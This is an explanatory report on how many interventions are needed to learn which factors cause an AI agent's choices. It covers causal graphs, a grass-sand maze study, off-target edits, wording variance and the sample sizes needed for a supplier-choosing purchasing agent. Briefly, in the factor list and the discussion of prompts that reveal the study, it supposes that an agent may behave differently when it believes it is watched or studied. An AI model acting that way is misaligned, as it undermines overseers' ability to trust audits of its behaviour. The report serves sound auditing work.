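# How many interventions are needed to learn the causes of an AI agent's choices

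## What it means to find the causes of an agent's choice

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, picks an action and carries it out, often many times in a row without anyone approving each step. Some agents control characters in simple computer games, while others run on large language models and buy goods, plan trips or write software for their users. A causal audit of an agent tries to establish, by experiment, which features of its surroundings and instructions affect its choices.

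A company that lets an agent place its orders would like price and quality to drive those orders, and would want to know if a badge on a web page did so instead. Reading the program does not settle this. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) observed that designers may know an agent's architecture, algorithms and training data and still be unable to predict its behaviour, because the parts interact in complicated ways. The auditor therefore treats the agent as a closed box, changes things outside it and records what the agent does.

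The theory comes from causal discovery, a field shared by statistics, computer science and philosophy that studies how to determine which variables influence which others. Experiments cost money, so much of the theory concerns how few are enough, and researchers have proved theorems about this. The number depends heavily on what the auditor wants to learn and may assume, so the definitions need care.

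### Causal graphs and interventions

In an audit, the *decision* is the recorded choice whose causes the auditor is looking for, and a *factor* is a feature of the agent's environment or instructions that might influence the decision. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Unless stated otherwise, the graph has no cycles.

A factor is a *direct cause* of the decision if, for at least one setting of the other listed variables, changing the factor while holding the others fixed changes the decision or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level is a direct cause of the flame, although it makes no difference while nobody presses the igniter. An *indirect cause* works through a chain, as when the gas knob changes the gas level, which changes the flame.

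Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are on the list. Suppose a marketplace puts the cheapest supplier at the top of the page, and a purchasing agent chooses whichever supplier is at the top. If the list contains price, page position and choice, price is an indirect cause that works through position. If the list leaves out position, price becomes a direct cause, even though nothing in the marketplace has changed.

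An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. For example, someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, which fixes the flame regardless of the gas. This is usually written do(Flame = low). The meat then cooks according to the new flame, while the knob and the gas level stay as they were. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrows out of it. Randomised trials work the same way, with a coin flip deciding the value.

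Cutting those incoming arrows matters because of *hidden common causes* (also called latent confounders), unrecorded variables that influence two or more recorded ones. Suppose suppliers with large marketing budgets buy sponsored labels and also write better product descriptions, and the purchase log records neither budgets nor descriptions. Labels and purchases will then be correlated even if the agent ignores labels. If the auditor assigns labels by coin flip, the budget no longer affects which products get one, and any remaining association must come from the label.

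### The grass-sand maze

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind published an early demonstration of this on agents in small grid-like computer games. One of their six cases was a T-shaped maze, where the agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right. One arm holds a pill that gives a reward. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary maze the pill is always on the left with one floor and on the right with the other.

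The researchers trained two agents. Agent A learned only in mazes with this fixed pairing, while agent B learned in all four combinations of floor and pill location. The researchers then acted as an analyst who does not know the training history and wants to find out whether the pill or something else guides the agent. They picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random, put the agent at the start and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. They also randomised the floor. The probabilities below are their estimates from 1,000 rollouts (complete simulated episodes).

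| What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the pill is placed on the left by intervention | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is placed on the right by intervention | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the "left" floor is laid by intervention | 0.996 | 0.515 |
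| Goes right when the "right" floor is laid by intervention | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The paper's text pairs sand with the left arm and its table pairs grass with it, but the comparison between the agents is the same either way. Agent A chooses an arm by the floor, and the pill's location hardly affects its choice. Agent B chooses by the pill's location. The recurring 0.996 probably represents a perfect record, because the researchers used an estimation method that never gives a probability of exactly 1, and it would give 0.996 for an agent that went left in each of about 250 runs.

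The arithmetic behind agent A's fall from 0.996 to 0.536 is short. Write T for the arm the agent ends in, R for the pill's location and F for the floor. The probability of going left when the pill is *seen* on the left is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

and the probability when somebody *puts* it there is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f).

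The two lines differ only in the last term. In the first line, the pill's location fixes the floor, so only one entry in the sum is nonzero, the one in which the floor also points left. The second line weights the two floors by how common each is overall. Wherever the pill is, Agent A goes left about 99.6% of the time on one floor and about 1.3% of the time on the other, so the average is 0.50 if the floors are equally common. A slightly uneven split of floors would explain the remaining difference.

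The second formula also shows why observation alone could not separate the two agents. The formula uses the probability of going left when the pill is on the left and the floor points right. That combination never occurs in the ordinary maze, so more runs would not provide the missing data. "Follow the floor" and "follow the pill" predict the same behaviour in every ordinary maze, but opposite behaviour once someone has moved the pill. The researchers' graph of the maze shows the floor and pill location with an unobserved common cause, C.

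Observation can also fail to show which way a causal arrow points. In another of the six cases, a blue and a red agent step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other copies it but takes a random step 10% of the time. After observation, the probability that blue was the leader stayed at 0.500. *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (Elahi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains that causal graphs are *Markov equivalent* when they imply the same set of conditional independencies, and that observational data typically cannot distinguish such graphs. The blue-leads and red-leads graphs are Markov equivalent. When the researchers forced the red agent to step left and blue stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823; when blue also stepped left, it fell to 0.361. An auditor of an agent's purchases can more easily tell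 the direction of arrows between page features and the choice, because the choice comes after the features, but still has trouble with arrows among the features themselves.

The maze was a teaching example, and its agents were small networks by later standards. Floor and pill were the only candidate causes, and the researchers could spot the floor by eye, which they warned would not be possible in general. They gave no confidence intervals and did not know how to automate the search for hypotheses. They named GPT-3, then a new language model, as a possible subject, and expected that finding the right hypotheses and interventions would be the harder part. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) has since worked on that scale and varied 12 environmental factors across 23 language models.

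### Causes that leave no trace

Inferring causal arrows from statistics requires one more assumption. This is *faithfulness*, the assumption that every causal link shows up as a statistical dependence and does not cancel out. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, summarizes it as "no causation without correlation".

Two kinds of cancellation could hide a cause from an auditor. In one, a factor influences the choice through two paths with opposite effects. Suppose the marketplace lists more expensive suppliers higher on the page, and the agent prefers both low prices and high positions. A price cut then makes a supplier more attractive to the agent but also moves it down the page. If the two effects are equally strong, price and choice look unrelated. An auditor who holds the position fixed will still find the effect of price.

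The other kind comes from factors that reverse one another's effects, and it can persist even in a randomised experiment. Suppose a sponsored label raises a supplier's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points when the agent has no particular instructions, and lowers it by 20 points when the user has told the agent to save money. If the auditor uses fair coin flips to set both the label and the instruction, the label's average effect is zero. The auditor has to compare label and no label separately under each instruction to see that the label matters.

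The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the causal links are drawn from any reasonable spread of values. Kennaway replies that some systems exist to cancel disturbances. A thermostat keeps a room at one temperature by offsetting the weather, so the better it works, the less the temperature correlates with either the heating or the weather. In his simulation of a simple controller, the controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity it directly acted on, but −0.999 with the outside disturbance, to which it had no direct link. Slightly changing the controller's settings or collecting more data does not remove this pattern.

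His argument is about observational data. He accepts that experiments can recover the true relations, although in some control systems the evidence for them is that changing one variable leaves another unchanged. The argument still has some force for AI agents. An agent told to keep monthly spending at a target is a controller. When prices rise, it may buy less, and total spending will then not reflect the change in price.

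### A purchasing agent and fifteen factors

The rest of this report uses the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company and has to choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch. The decision has two values, one for each supplier. Fifteen factors might affect its choice, and each has two settings.

| | Factor | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price | Alder dearer | Alder cheaper |
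| 2 | Rating | Alder lower | Alder higher |
| 3 | Number of reviews | Alder fewer | Alder more |
| 4 | Page position | Alder second | Alder first |
| 5 | Sponsored label on Alder | absent | present |
| 6 | Platform's "top choice" badge on Alder | absent | present |
| 7 | Expert recommendation for Alder | absent | present |
| 8 | Best-seller claim for Alder | absent | present |
| 9 | "Few left" notice for Alder | absent | present |
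| 10 | Wording of Alder's return rate | one in ten returned | nine in ten kept |
| 11 | Free shipping from Alder | absent | present |
| 12 | "No returns" notice for Alder | absent | present |
| 13 | Instruction to save money | absent | present |
| 14 | Instruction to prefer high ratings | absent | present |
| 15 | Notice that a manager will check the order | absent | present |

The suppliers are invented, but researchers have tested versions of the first fourteen factors on real agents. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewrote the pages of a shopping site before the agent saw them. They varied prices, ratings, persuasive lines such as a best-seller claim, and statements about the user, such as one saying the user was on a tight budget. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock marketplace. They shuffled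 eight products around the page, attached sponsored, endorsement and scarcity tags at random, and varied the price, rating and number of reviews. The wording of the return rate comes from *A Cue's Hidden Price*, in which Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a product's price could rise before a sales line no longer made up for the increase. The fifteenth factor is there because an agent may behave differently when it believes someone is watching.

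Using two settings per factor is a simplification. Price can take any number of values, and Buecheler and colleagues used eight premiums between 0 and 26%. An auditor who tests only a small price gap may miss an effect that a larger gap would reveal.

Fifteen two-valued factors have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of settings. There are also 32,768 possible sets of direct causes of the decision, since each factor either is or isn't a direct cause. The number of possible causal graphs is far larger. Three variables allow 25 graphs, and sixteen variables (the fifteen factors and the decision) allow more than 10⁴⁶.

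### Factors, experiments and runs

The number of interventions can mean at least three things: the number of factors the auditor changes, the number of experiments, or the number of runs. A *run* is one episode in which the agent makes its decision once. An *experiment* is one choice of which factors to set together, repeated over many runs.

The numbers of factors, experiments and runs can differ widely, as three audits of the purchasing agent show. In the first, the auditor randomises only the sponsored label for 1,000 runs, which changes one factor in one experiment. In the second, the auditor tests fifteen factors one at a time with 200 runs each, which takes fifteen experiments and 3,000 runs. In the third, the auditor flips a separate coin for each of the fifteen factors before every run, which changes all fifteen in a single experiment of 3,000 runs.

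Most theorems count experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) defines an experiment as a choice of variables to randomise, including the choice to randomise none and only observe. It assumes that each experiment reveals the true pattern of dependence and independence among the variables, as if it had infinitely many runs. This assumption is normal in the field. Elahi and colleagues compared six earlier methods and found that five required unlimited data from each intervention. The sixth could work with limited data, but only if the causal graph was a tree, meaning that no two variables are connected by more than one route.

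The auditor's work, however, depends on the number of runs. In the game with the red and blue agents, forcing red to the left is one experiment, no matter how many times it is run. A single run never raised the probability that blue was leading above 0.823. Ten independent runs, in which blue went left five times and right five times, would raise the odds that blue was leading to about 125 to one.

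Real audits of purchasing agents also have few factors and many runs. In Buecheler and colleagues' audit, a single condition tests one sales line on six pairs of products at eight price premiums, with 24 runs for each combination, or 1,152 runs. Across those runs, the auditors set the price premium, which product carries the line and which product comes first. The theorists would count this as one experiment on three factors. The whole audit, with many lines and seven models, took 113,472 runs.

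The meaning of "intervention" varies between papers. Cherep and colleagues use it for each of the ten persuasive texts they inserted into pages, while Elahi and colleagues treat setting a variable to one value and setting it to another as separate actions. The first thing to check about a reported number of interventions is therefore what the researchers counted.

### What the auditor may want to learn

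The most common question is which factors directly cause one decision. For the purchasing agent, the answer is a subset of the fifteen factors, perhaps price, rating, position and the instruction to save money. The auditor does not need to know how the factors influence one another. In principle, one experiment can be enough, because setting every variable except the decision from outside reveals all of the decision's direct causes.

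A price cut may also affect orders indirectly, by changing where the platform ranks the seller. A seller on a live marketplace wants to know the whole effect, but an auditor who fixes the page position by hand removes the indirect part. To include it, the auditor must change the price and let the platform rank the suppliers as it normally would.

Someone who wants the whole graph needs to answer both of these questions and also find every arrow among the factors, such as whether price influences position or whether the number of reviews influences the platform's badge. The experiment that suits the first question, randomising all fifteen factors at once, cannot reveal any of these arrows because, as Eberhardt and colleagues explain, randomising a variable shows what it influences but hides what influences it. The auditor therefore needs several experiments that leave different factors free.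 Hidden common causes complicate the problem further. Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim, in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*, first find which variables are direct or indirect causes of which, then the arrows, then the hidden variables, and each stage has its own count of experiments.

Even a complete graph leaves out how strongly the factors act and in what combinations. That information is in the *response function*, the rule that gives the probability of each choice for every combination of factor values. Allouah and colleagues found that page position was a cause of the choice for all three models they analysed, so the three graphs are the same on this point. But by their estimates, moving a product from the last column of the page to the first roughly tripled its odds of being chosen with GPT-4.1 and cut them by about a quarter with Claude Sonnet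 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the purchasing agent, a response function with no simplifying assumptions has 32,768 entries. At 24 runs per entry, estimating them all would take 786,432 runs, nearly seven times as many as Buecheler and colleagues' entire audit.

Finally, the auditor may already have an account of the agent's choices and want to check it. The account can come from the developer, an earlier audit or the agent itself. Allouah and colleagues' standard prompt, for example, told the agent to explain which factors had influenced its decision before it bought anything. Checking "it chose Alder because Alder was cheaper" is a narrower task than finding the causes from scratch, because the auditor can test only the cases where competing accounts predict different choices. In the grass-sand maze, "agent A goes to the pill" matched about 99% of ordinary runs but failed about half the time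 when the researchers moved the pill.

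## Turning each candidate factor into a manipulation that changes one thing

The auditor needs to be able to change one factor at a time, whichever of these things they want to learn. This was easy in the grass-sand maze, because moving the pill to the other arm didn't change the floor. But a purchasing agent built on a language model reads its surroundings as text, and editing text usually changes several things at once.

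### From a list to a set of edits

The auditor first lists the features that might matter, chooses settings for each and checks that every combination of settings makes sense. In the list of fifteen, the "no returns" notice clashes with the return rate, because buyers cannot have sent back one in ten units of a product that can't be returned. Rewriting the notice to cover only this order solves the problem. Free shipping clashes with price if the page shows a total that includes delivery, because free shipping then also lowers the price shown for Alder. The page should show the item's price separately.

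The auditor can then draw each factor's setting at random, independently of the others. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with factors that had two to eight values each, except for a few that they did not build into every environment. They also varied secondary details, such as how specific the task instructions were, but left these out of their main statistical model. The purchasing audit could vary the product category and supplier names in the same way, so its results do not depend on one page about printer paper.

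Tuning the pages beforehand can bias the result. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost none of the behaviour they wanted to study, and had to rework their environments until it appeared. Suppose an auditor reworks a page, always with the badge on it, until the agent buys from Alder, and then removes the badge. Alder's share will probably fall even if the badge has no effect, because the auditor stopped at a page where the agent happened to buy from Alder with the badge present. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly drawn factor settings and models.

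The auditor also needs to know whether the agent registered the change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the gender in 100 short patient descriptions and asked two language models "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. The purpose was to confirm that a statistical test could detect a strong effect, but an auditor can use a similar question to check a manipulation, such as which supplier has a badge. If the agent cannot tell, perhaps because its browser dropped the image, the auditor cannot infer anything about its preferences from the lack of a badge effect. A correct answer shows only that the agent can find the badge when asked. The question belongs in separate runs, because asking it during a purchase would draw the agent's attention to the badge.

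### Why a factor always comes with its wording

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped every gendered word in one version and paraphrased one sentence, leaving the gender alone, in another. The smaller of two DeepSeek-R1 models changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the gender swap and 14.1% of the time after the paraphrase. The first rate looks like gender bias on its own, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two (p = 0.27). For the larger model the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference that chance explains less well (p = 0.04).

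Changing a patient's gender in a language model's prompt requires choosing specific words. The edit might replace "he" with "she", "male" with "female", or one first name with another. Each edit is a *compound treatment*, which combines the intended change with its wording. If every wording has the same effect, a condition known in causal inference as *treatment variation irrelevance*, the choice of wording doesn't matter. Otherwise, "the effect of gender" is ill-defined because it has no single value. The auditor can then study one exact text and limit the claim to it, or average over many versions and report how much their effects differ.

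Meaning-preserving edits therefore provide a baseline. Rerunning an unchanged prompt is too weak a comparison because it measures only the randomness in the agent's output. In a reanalysis of a medical triage study, Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of edit on three questions and two models, for 24 combinations. Fourteen had effects larger than the output's randomness, but twelve of those could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. Some of the drop may be because the two comparisons used different statistics. Across five measures of change, only 5 of 120 tests against paraphrases were significant.

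The baseline edit should also be about as large as the edit under test. On one of the triage questions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

A paraphrase baseline can be too strict if the paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, because a real effect then has to exceed more than the effect of rewording. It can be too lenient if a language model wrote the paraphrases, because these can be unusually gentle. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the right answer and confirmed that 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the crucial information. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy under the worst paraphrases and 6.5 under the worst typos and spacing errors. GPT-5 lost 5.7 and 9.3 points, respectively.

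Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but swapping to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Unlike paraphrases, which push answers both ways, a real factor tends to push them one way. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore measure how much each wording of the badge raises or lowers Alder's share. If one wording raises it and another lowers it, much of the effect comes from the wording.

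### Why more runs cannot replace more wordings

Suppose the auditor writes m wordings of a setting and runs each one r times. The average over all the runs has

variance = s_w²/m + s²/(mr),

where s_w² is the variance between wordings and s² is the variance between runs of the same wording. More runs per wording shrink only the second term. However large r becomes, the variance never falls below s_w²/m.

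The auditor wants to know how often the agent picks Alder when the "few left" notice is present, averaged over reasonable wordings of the notice. Suppose the average is 50% and the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so s_w² = 0.01. The agent picks one of two suppliers in each run, so the variance between runs for a wording with rate p is p(1 − p). Averaged over wordings, this is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

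| Wordings (m) | Runs per wording (r) | Total runs | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

Running one wording ten times as often lowers the standard error by half a point, while spreading the original 200 runs over ten wordings cuts it by more than half. An auditor who ignored the variation between wordings would calculate √(0.24/2,000), or 1.1 points, for the second row, but the real error is about nine times that.

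Psychologists have known about this mistake since Clark described it in 1973. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains that the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" is treating the particular words in a study as if they were the only ones of interest, which produces false positives. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the variation between wordings alongside the effects of the factors. Simulations in Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) showed that confidence intervals which ignore prompt variation miss the true value more often as the data grow, because the intervals get narrower while the ignored error stays the same.

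How much this matters depends on s_w, which differs greatly between tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined models that score recorded behaviour against a written instruction. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 over repeated calls and 0.52 over paraphrases. In Messing's safety-rating data, by contrast, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of judging model contributed 43.8%. The prompt's share of the variance also depends on the outcome measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were but only 4% in how many it produced. Some of their prompts changed the strategy, such as by assigning a persona, so rewording alone would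 probably explain less than 36%.

Messing therefore recommends a small pilot to find out where the variance lies. The pilot needs more than a few wordings. In a simulated example with four prompts from Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the 95% interval for the variance between prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore suggests using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before data collection starts. For the purchasing agent, "only 3 left" and "low stock" could pass as equivalent, but not "selling fast", because it also implies that other buyers like the product, which the best-seller claim is meant to test. Near-identical wordings make s_w look smaller than it is.

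If wordings cost nothing, one run of each would be best. Writing and checking them takes work, however, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best compromise for a coding benchmark, where new problems play the role of new wordings. In the notation used here, if a wording costs c_w and a run costs c_r, the best number of runs per wording is

r* = √(s²c_w / (s_w²c_r)).

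If a checked wording of the "few left" notice uses as much of the budget as 16 runs, r* is √(24 × 16), or about 20. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, unlimited reruns of the same problems would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. The choices of a purchasing agent that is close to indifferent between two suppliers vary much more from run to run, so repeating runs helps more there.

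### When an edit moves other factors

Some edits also change a second factor. Suppose the script that lowers Alder's price also reloads the listing, and in 30% of those runs the reload moves Alder from second place to first. If price has no effect and first place adds 20 percentage points, the auditor will attribute 0.3 × 20 = 6 points to the price cut. Because the auditor drew price and position independently, a correlation between the intended price and the recorded position reveals the fault, but only if the auditor saved each page as the agent received it. The auditor can then remove the false effect by comparing prices within each position. If the reload moved Alder every time, more runs would not help, just as more runs of the ordinary maze could not separate floor from pill.

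An edit can also change what the agent assumes about details the page leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the regular price. When they had the model fill in blanks about the situation, a higher price raised its guesses of the last price paid, the competitor's price and the days until expiry. Its simulated purchases first rose and then fell as the price went up, while those of about 1,000 human respondents fell steadily.

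Gui and Toubia consider two remedies. Stating the other variables in the prompt keeps them fixed but makes them artificially prominent. Explaining the experiment to the model improved the results for every model they tested, but in an audit it would reveal to the agent that it is being studied. They wanted the model to imitate people. An auditor may not need either remedy, because an agent that guesses quality from price during an audit probably does so on real orders too, and the guess is part of how price affects its choice. The auditor has to state the quality only to measure the effect of price at a known quality.

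Researchers call edits that hit unintended variables *off-target interventions*. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) studies how they change the number of interventions needed to find a whole causal graph. In its model, the experimenter chooses an action, but which variables the action sets is random. An action *cuts* the link between two variables if it sets exactly one of them, and cutting a link reveals which way its arrow points. The faulty price script always sets the price and also sets the position 30% of the time, so it cuts the link between them with probability 0.7. Cutting the link therefore takes about 1.4 attempts on average (1/0.7), while an edit that set only the price would take one.

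To check a proposed graph, the experimenter must cut every arrow that could be reversed on its own without changing what observational data show. Choo and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to *stochastic set cover*, the problem of drawing random sets until they cover every item on a list. For a graph with n variables, a fast algorithm can keep the expected number of interventions within a factor proportional to log n of the minimum. Doing substantially better is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is likely to achieve it.

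Finding an unknown graph is harder than checking a known one. Suppose a central variable is linked to n − 1 outer ones, and no action can set the central variable. All the arrows lead away from one of the outer variables. An experimenter who knew which one could confirm it with one action, but without that knowledge the number of actions needed is proportional to n. No search method can therefore be guaranteed to need only about as many actions as checking the true graph. Choo and colleagues instead compare their algorithm with the number of actions needed to check the hardest graph that fits the observational data, and prove that it stays within a factor proportional to log⁴ n of that number. For the sixteen variables in the purchasing example, log₂ n is 4 and its fourth power is 256, so the guarantee is too loose to use for planning an audit.

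The proofs also assume that the experimenter knows each action's chance of cutting each link and can see which variables each action set. Saved pages show which variables were set, and a pilot can estimate the chances. Without those estimates the guarantee fails, because there may be only one useful action and the experimenter would have to try them all to find it. If no action ever cuts a link that needs cutting, no algorithm can recover the graph.

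### When a factor is missing from the list

Suppose delivery time affects the agent's choices but is not among the fifteen factors. How this omission affects the results depends on whether and how delivery time varies during the audit.

If every test page promises delivery in two days, the audit can't measure how delivery time affects the agent's choices. The estimates for other factors hold for two-day delivery but may be wrong for other delivery times, for example if the agent ignores price whenever an order would arrive late. The audit data will look normal, so the first sign of the problem is likely to be a wrong prediction about real orders.

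If delivery time varies from page to page independently of the fifteen factors, the estimates of the factors' average effects remain correct, but the agent seems more erratic than it is. Suppose an auditor does 50 runs on each of several pages, with the same settings of all fifteen factors, and the average rate is 50%. Chance alone would make the pages' rates vary with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, something other than the fifteen factors is adding variation of about 13 points (√(15² − 7²)). The auditor can look for it by comparing the pages with the highest and lowest rates.

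Omitting delivery time causes the most error when it changes together with a listed factor. A large badge might push the delivery line below the part of the page that the agent reads, and the audit would then attribute to the badge an effect that comes from the missing line. More runs with the same badge would make the wrong answer look more certain. A smaller badge that leaves the line in view would reveal the mistake, so the versions of a manipulation should differ in size and placement as well as wording.

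## Randomising every factor at once, and how many runs that takes

An auditor with a clean manipulation for each of the fifteen factors can vary them all at once by flipping a coin for each factor before every run. This usually takes far fewer runs than testing the factors one at a time. For a single decision, this one experiment reveals every direct cause, given enough runs and no effects that cancel out.

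### Why one experiment is enough

Kocaoglu and colleagues give the argument as a simple baseline for their faster methods. Setting each factor by coin flip deletes every arrow into it on the causal graph, including any from hidden common causes. Each factor is then statistically independent of the other factors and of everything unrecorded that might also influence the choice.

Suppose the "top choice" badge is not a direct cause of the choice. The two could still be associated if some other route through the graph linked them. But no route can start with an arrow into the badge, because a coin flip now determines whether the badge appears. A route that starts with an arrow out of the badge would have to pass through another listed factor, such as page position, and the coin flips have deleted the arrows into those as well. The badge and the choice are therefore independent. (A route through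 something off the list, such as the agent's guess about quality, counts as a direct arrow.)

The same argument works in algebra. Let f(x, r, u) be the probability that the agent picks Alder when the badge has setting x (1 for present, 0 for absent), the other fourteen factors have the combination r, and the hidden influences have the value u. The difference between Alder's share with the badge and without it is

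τ = Σ_r Σ_u [f(1, r, u) − f(0, r, u)] × P(r) × P(u).

The weights P(r) and P(u) are the same with and without the badge only because the auditor drew the badge independently of everything else. If τ is not zero, the badge changes the choice for at least one combination of the other factors, which is the definition of a direct cause.

Survey researchers call τ the *average marginal component effect* and use it in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features the researcher has randomised. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that the difference between two averages estimates τ correctly, even if one factor's effect depends on the others. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) used this design on twelve language models in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*.

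Kocaoglu and colleagues also prove that the auditor doesn't have to randomise every factor, as long as the randomised ones include all the direct causes of the agent's choice. Leaving out a direct cause can produce a wrong answer. For example, if the auditor randomises price but the platform still uses price to set page position, and position affects the agent's choice, price will look like a direct cause even if the agent ignores it.

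An experiment of this kind finds the direct causes of one decision. Finding the direct causes of every variable this way takes one experiment per variable, as *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (2012) also points out. The purchasing example would take sixteen.

### When only the match matters

The argument guarantees that a nonzero τ indicates a direct cause. The converse requires faithfulness, because a direct cause can have a τ of zero if its effects cancel. An example is the sponsored label whose effect reverses when the agent is instructed to save money.

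| Alder's share | No instruction to save | Instruction to save | Average with fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label absent | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Label present | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The agent picks Alder 40% of the time when the label and the instruction match (both present or both absent) and 60% of the time when they differ. Both are direct causes of the choice, but neither alone predicts it when each is set by a separate fair coin flip.

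Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, study this pattern, which logicians call *exclusive or*. If the three variables were completely independent, the label, the instruction and a choice of Alder would occur together in 1/8 of runs, or 12.5%. Here they occur together in 1/4 × 0.4, or 10%, so a test on all three variables detects the link. In observational data, such a test could not show which variable was the effect of the other two. Here the auditor set the label and the instruction by coin flip, so the choice must be the effect.

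One remedy is to test pairs of factors as well as single ones. Fifteen factors form 105 pairs, and the auditor can test them all on the runs already collected. Testing pairs can still miss a choice that depends on whether an odd number of three factors are present, and there are 455 sets of three to test. Marx and colleagues say it is unknown how often such higher-order patterns occur in real data.

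The other remedy is to make the odds uneven. If the instruction is present with probability q, the label's average effect in percentage points is

20(1 − q) − 20q = 20(1 − 2q).

This is zero for a fair coin but 10 points if q is 0.25. But uneven odds can hide other effects. A label that adds 30 points without the instruction and subtracts 10 with it has an average effect of 10 points under a fair coin and zero if q is 0.75. The auditor could use one value of q for half the runs and another for the rest. If the label's effect depends only on the instruction, its average is a straight line in q, so it cannot be zero at both values unless the label has no effect with or without the instruction.

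In a finite audit, a near-cancellation that leaves an average effect of one point is as hard to detect as an exact one. Marx and colleagues cite evidence that near-violations of faithfulness are surprisingly common in finite samples.

### How many runs

Let m be the number of runs at each setting of a factor, and p the probability that the agent picks Alder. The difference between the two observed shares has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/m. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, uses the standard rule that an effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero for the experiment to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, a margin for bad luck. Setting the smallest effect of interest, δ, equal to that many standard errors gives

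m = 2p(1 − p)(z_{1−α/2} + z_{power})² / δ²,

where α is the significance level and the z terms are the 1.96 and 0.84. For p = 0.5 and an effect of 10 percentage points, m is 0.5 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 392. Two settings therefore need 784 runs.

Those 784 runs are enough to estimate the effects of all fifteen factors. About half of them have the badge and half do not, so comparing the two halves gives the badge's effect. The same runs also divide roughly in half by price, by rating and by every other factor. Doctors have used this design to test two drugs on the same patients. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase or a placebo and also to aspirin or a placebo, so every patient counted in both comparisons.

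An auditor who changes one factor at a time needs 392 runs of the unchanged page and 392 of each of the fifteen altered pages, or 6,272 in total. Each altered page provides information about only one factor. All fifteen comparisons use the unchanged page, so giving it a larger share of the runs reduces the total, to about 4,650 with the best split. That is still about six times as many as the joint experiment needs.

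| Smallest effect to detect | All factors at once | All at once, corrected for fifteen tests | One at a time, 16 equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 196 | 360 | 1,568 |
| 10 points | 784 | 1,430 | 6,272 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 5,710 | 25,088 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 35,660 | 156,800 |

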